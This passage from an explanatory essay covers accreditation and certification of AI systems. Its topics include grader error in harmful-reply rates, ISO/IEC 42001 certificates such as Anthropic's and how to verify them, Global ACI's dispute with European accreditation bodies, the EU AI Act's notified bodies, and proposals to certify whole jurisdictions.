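The grader makes mistakes too. If validation shows that it misses one harmful reply in ten and wrongly flags one harmless reply in fifty, the true rate *p* satisfies 0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.05, which gives about 3.4 per cent. A laboratory that reported only "5 per cent" would leave out both problems.

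Traceability is the requirement that fits AI testing worst. A laboratory can link its scales to the kilogram through a series of calibrations, but there is no unit of harmfulness. Where such a link is impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts other suitable references, such as a reference material or an agreed method. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a fixed set of replies that a panel of experts has graded and that every laboratory uses to check its grader. As long as each laboratory relies on its own experts, a difference between 5 per cent harmful replies at one and 3 per cent at another may reflect only different ideas of harm.

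In proficiency testing, an organiser gives several laboratories the same item and compares their results. This should work well for a model that anyone can download, because every laboratory can test an identical copy with identical settings. It works badly for a chatbot that the developer hosts and may update during the testing, so the organiser would need the developer to keep one version unchanged until every laboratory had finished.

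A careful laboratory could probably get accredited for a modest claim, such as how often one version of a chatbot gives harmful replies to a defined set of requests, under a stated grading method. Accreditation could not cover a finding that a chatbot is "safe", because no defined test produces that result.

### Accredited laboratories and ISO/IEC 25336

Accreditation already exists for some narrow AI tests. The American laboratory iBeta tests whether photographs, masks and other fakes can fool face-recognition systems, under accreditation from NVLAP, a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The test suits ISO/IEC 17025 well because an international standard describes the method and the laboratory can count how many fakes get through. No laboratory is known to be accredited for testing the general behaviour of chatbots.

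A shortage of agreed methods is probably one reason. The committee that writes ISO and IEC's AI standards has been working on this. In October 2024 it decided to combine an overview of AI testing and a guide to verification and validation into a series called "Testing of AI", according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Australia, Britain and the United States objected to holding a ballot on a proposed specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems.

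Besides test methods, a product certificate needs rules for which tests a product must take, what counts as a pass, and how often to repeat the tests. Such a set of rules is called a conformity assessment scheme, and ISO/IEC 25336 is meant to give a high-level framework and guidance for developing schemes for AI systems. At the same meeting, the committee approved a joint working group for it with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 25336 was then a newly approved project, and the committee planned to renumber it ISO/IEC 42007, so information on its progress may appear under either number.

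A scheme of this kind could use the supplier's existing certificate. ISO notes that certification under ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of a wider scheme for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. For triage software, the scheme could require a certified AI management system and a laboratory's measurement of how many emergencies the software misses. The scheme's owner would still have to set the limit for missed emergencies, since a high-level framework is unlikely to specify one.

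## Relying on an AI certificate from another country

Suppose the German supplier has built its triage software on Claude, a language model from the American developer Anthropic. The supplier's bid to the Australian hospital includes both its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and Anthropic's. Anyone can check most of what matters about Anthropic's certificate with a few look-ups. Whether a buyer or regulator must accept it is a separate, legal question.

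### Checking Anthropic's certificate

The hospital first needs to know the certificate's scope, because a genuine certificate for the wrong product is no use to it. When Anthropic (2025) announced the certification of its "AI management system" on 13 January 2025, it didn't state the scope but said the certificate was in its online Trust Center. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface, and refers users of the consumer versions to another page. The certificate therefore probably covers software built on the programming interface, but it may not cover a nurse's personal account. Microsoft (2025) was more precise about its own certificate, naming Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat.

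Even a scope that includes the programming interface covers only how Anthropic manages Claude, not what the German supplier has done with it.

The hospital can next check with the certifier, Schellman Compliance. According to Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, anyone can look up a client's current status in its directory. A first certificate from January 2025 would normally run for three years, but Schellman could suspend or withdraw it earlier, and a saved copy wouldn't show that. If the directory has no valid entry, the certificate may have lapsed or be a forgery. The hospital could also ask whether later audits followed ISO/IEC 42006, which came out six months after the announcement.

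The certifier's accreditation must cover AI. Anthropic names ANAB as Schellman's accreditation body, and Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* has a banner calling the firm the first that ANAB accredited for ISO 42001. The hospital should confirm this with ANAB, since a certifier can hold accreditations from several bodies for different standards. For example, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman lists information security and predates ISO/IEC 42001, so it does not support an AI certificate. If no accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, the audit may still have been good, but no accreditation body has checked the certifier's AI work.

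The fourth check is ANAB's own status, so the hospital should find ANAB in Global ACI's list of recognised accreditation bodies and read its scopes. The recognition mark on the certificate is not enough, because a non-member may be using it. Germany's DAkkS, which was not yet a member in April 2026, reported then that non-members could keep using the IAF and ILAC logos if they had sent a letter of intent to join. Under a resolution in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (2025), bodies that joined as full members at the start kept the scopes that IAF and ILAC had published for them by the end of 2025. For ANAB these included management system certification, though IAF's final list had no sub-scope for AI. If ANAB were missing from Global ACI's list, the hospital itself would have to judge this American accreditation body.

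Public databases are the last check because they provide the weakest evidence. Global ACI's website links to CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates. If the certificate is missing there, that is a reason to ask Schellman, but if the entry shows a different scope or status, that is a reason not to rely on the certificate. Other registers can give little detail. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date, but no scope, certifier or accreditation body.

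Press reports are no substitute for these checks. An article by the Center for European Policy Analysis names OpenAI among the companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained one later or left it off the page, or the article may be wrong. A buyer should ask OpenAI for the certificate.

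### Four routes to acceptance

A certificate can pass every check and still have no legal effect abroad, because the accreditation bodies' agreements with one another do not bind their governments. DAkkS points out that legal effect has to come from a law or a contract.

A government can disregard the arrangement, as the EU does for its carbon border charge. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods must pay for the emissions from making them, and an independent verifier must confirm the figures. The verifier, wherever it is based, needs accreditation from a national accreditation body in the EU or the European Economic Area, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026). Accreditation from a Global ACI signatory elsewhere does not meet this requirement.

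A private contract is the simplest way to rely on a foreign certificate. The hospital can require an accredited certificate and add terms that the arrangement lacks, such as a scope that names the triage software and immediate notice of any suspension. These terms bind only the hospital and its supplier.

A regulator can refer to the arrangement in its rules, for instance by copying Global ACI's model clause. This saves the regulator from investigating dozens of foreign accreditation bodies, and new signatories qualify without a change in the law. However, the regulator then relies on those bodies' peers to assess them, and it normally can't read the peers' reports.

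Governments can also agree to accept assessments by bodies that the other government has named as competent. The EU and Australia have had such an agreement since 1999, covering goods that include machinery and telecommunications equipment. No such agreement is known to cover AI management systems. DAkkS argues that trade agreements could refer to the arrangement on the basis of Global ACI's peer evaluation.

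Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade comes closest to a general duty to accept foreign certificates. It requires members to accept the results of one another's conformity assessment "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to their own. When members judge a foreign body's competence, they must take into account verified compliance with international guides, for instance through accreditation. Accreditation therefore helps a certifier, but the importing government still decides whether the assurance is equivalent.

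Article 6 would probably not help the German supplier much, because the agreement covers products and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation. The agreement also excludes specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases, so it would not cover a public hospital's tender.

### Is one accreditation enough?

The British certifier BSI already held accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from UKAS and the Dutch body RvA when it announced a third, from ANAB, in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). Certifiers would have little reason to pay for a second accreditation if one were enough for their certificates to be accepted in every country.

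BSI's explanation suggests that one accreditation is not enough. BSI expects ANAB's accreditation to give confidence to "the US market and beyond", which implies that some American customers prefer an American accreditation body to a British one. The missing AI sub-scope could be part of the reason, because without it the arrangement didn't provide full equivalence for AI certificates. But it can't be the whole reason, because Schellman, a Florida company, held a British accreditation for information security in 2022, even though information security has its own sub-scope.

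BSI's three accreditations may also have more innocent explanations. Large certifiers often work through separate companies in different countries, and EU law generally sends a certifier to the accreditation body of the member state where it is established. Having three accreditations is also good advertising. BSI gives no example of a customer or regulator refusing a certificate because it had the wrong accreditation. It also says the ANAB accreditation is relevant in China, Japan and Germany, but mentions no accreditation from those countries.

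On this evidence, a second accreditation mostly makes a certificate more familiar to the people relying on it. A private buyer who has checked the signatory's status can reasonably accept a certificate with only one accreditation. Whether a regulator can accept it depends on the wording of its rules, and if these name a particular national body, adding a second foreign accreditation does not help.

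### Why the EU AI Act is harder

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets legal requirements for AI systems and has its own rules on who may check them. The rules on notified bodies, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models such as Claude, have applied since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but CEPA reports that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding ones until 2027 and 2028. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

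For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, with no outside check required. Biometric systems need assessment by a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the notified body that already examines a medical device also examines its AI in many cases. Triage software sold in Germany could fall into two of these groups, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use and such software will often be a medical device.

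A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments that EU law requires. It must be a legal entity under a member state's law, independent of the providers it assesses, and competent. An accreditation certificate is the usual evidence of competence, but an applicant without one can submit other documents.

As an American company with an American accreditation, Schellman does not qualify as a notified body under the EU AI Act. Under Article 39, bodies from outside the EU can take on this role only if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A foreign certifier can also set up a company in a member state and apply there. Its home accreditation would show experience but would not replace the designation.

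An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies adopted the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 in March 2026, but they took over ISO's text "without any modification" and added no annex linking its clauses to the Act. The new prefix makes the certificate easier to mistake for proof of compliance because it suggests EU approval.

Suppliers want the legal advantage of a presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a provider meets the requirements a standard covers. Only a harmonised standard gives this presumption, and the European Commission must first request the standard and then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first standard written to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. According to CEPA, it covers how providers of high-risk systems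 organise and document their quality controls, and will give the presumption once the Commission formally recognises it.

The two standards also have different requirements. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own risk criteria. The Act sets requirements for the system itself, including data quality, accuracy, event logs and human oversight. The German supplier could hold a valid certificate and still break the law because nurses can't effectively override its software. Much of the supplier's paperwork would still be useful, since both standards require documented responsibilities and risk management. CEPA expects companies to adopt both and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost.

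### Europe's dispute with Global ACI

EU law also governs accreditation bodies. Under Regulation 765/2008, each member state has at most one national accreditation body, which may not seek profit or compete with certifiers or other national accreditation bodies. In return, authorities throughout the EU must accept certificates from certifiers that any peer-evaluated national body has accredited. DAkkS therefore describes recognition under EA's mark as more binding than recognition under the IAF and ILAC marks, which create no strict duty to accept certificates.

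DAkkS feared that joining Global ACI, then often called GLOBAC, would force it to break this law. Germany's accreditation advisory board at first declined to recommend membership, for legal and practical reasons (DAkkS, *There is new hope for an agreement on GLOBAC*, 2025). In July 2025 DAkkS again refused to approve Global ACI's code of conduct, and according to DAkkS's *Code of Conduct for GLOBAC* (2025), other European accreditation bodies did not approve it either.

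EA's members met in September to decide whether EA should apply to join Global ACI. They agreed to apply, but EA demanded that Global ACI delete the words "engage in trade" from its constitution and stop requiring members to follow documents that conflict with national or regional law. EA also threatened to reconsider membership (European co-operation for Accreditation, 2025). The German body DAkkS went further in *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* (2025) and called for a year's delay to the launch, which Global ACI did not grant.

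An exception for national law could have weakened the arrangement by letting members invoke their own law to escape inconvenient rules. EA's wording limited this danger because members would still have to meet every mandatory requirement for applying ISO/IEC 17011 and the standards for certifiers and certified companies, which are the requirements a buyer relies on. Without the exception, DAkkS could hardly sign a document that EU law forbade it to follow.

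Legal experts from both sides settled the main points by the end of November 2025, and DAkkS sent its letter of intent on 27 December, according to DAkkS's *Possible agreement between GLOBAC and 41 WTO Member States*. The revised constitution gives national law precedence over Global ACI's requirements. It also bars Global ACI from operating "for the purpose or with the effect of entering into market competition", as European co-operation for Accreditation (2026) reported in May. Members were to vote on this text on 18 June.

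The amendments very probably passed, although no published result of the vote has been found. DAkkS had said that Germany's economy ministry would make the final decision on joining, and only once Global ACI had fully met EA's requirements. On 23 September Global ACI announced that DAkkS had joined.

The Commission wants to merge Regulation 765/2008 with the rules on market surveillance and standardisation in a European Product Act. In May 2026 it still planned to publish a draft in the third quarter of the year. EA wants to keep the regulation's core principles. The 2008 rules apply until the EU adopts a new law.

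### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different system, in which states would set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or AI projects. A country would pass if its oversight of AI developers met international minimum standards. The model comes partly from aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well states supervise their airlines and leaves the airlines themselves to national authorities.

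Countries would enforce the certificate through trade restrictions. Certified countries could ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

| | Global ACI's arrangement | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | Accreditation bodies | A country's system for overseeing AI |
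| By whom | Other accreditation bodies | An international organisation set up by states |
| What happens on failure | Suspension or loss of recognition for some or all scopes | Import bans and export controls by certified countries |

Global ACI's arrangement has the great advantage of already being in place. It needs no treaty, and a company can obtain an accredited certificate even if its government has no interest in regulating AI. But it depends on companies wanting to be certified. A developer that trains a dangerous model without applying for a certificate breaks none of the arrangement's rules, and neither does the country where it works.

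Jurisdictional certification would cover that developer, because a state can impose duties on every company in its territory and would lose trade if it did not. It would be difficult to apply to the most powerful states, the United States and China. They would have to let an international organisation deny them certification, and other countries would have to be willing to stop trading AI goods with whichever one was denied. A country that depends on American models or Chinese electronics might well prefer to ignore the result.
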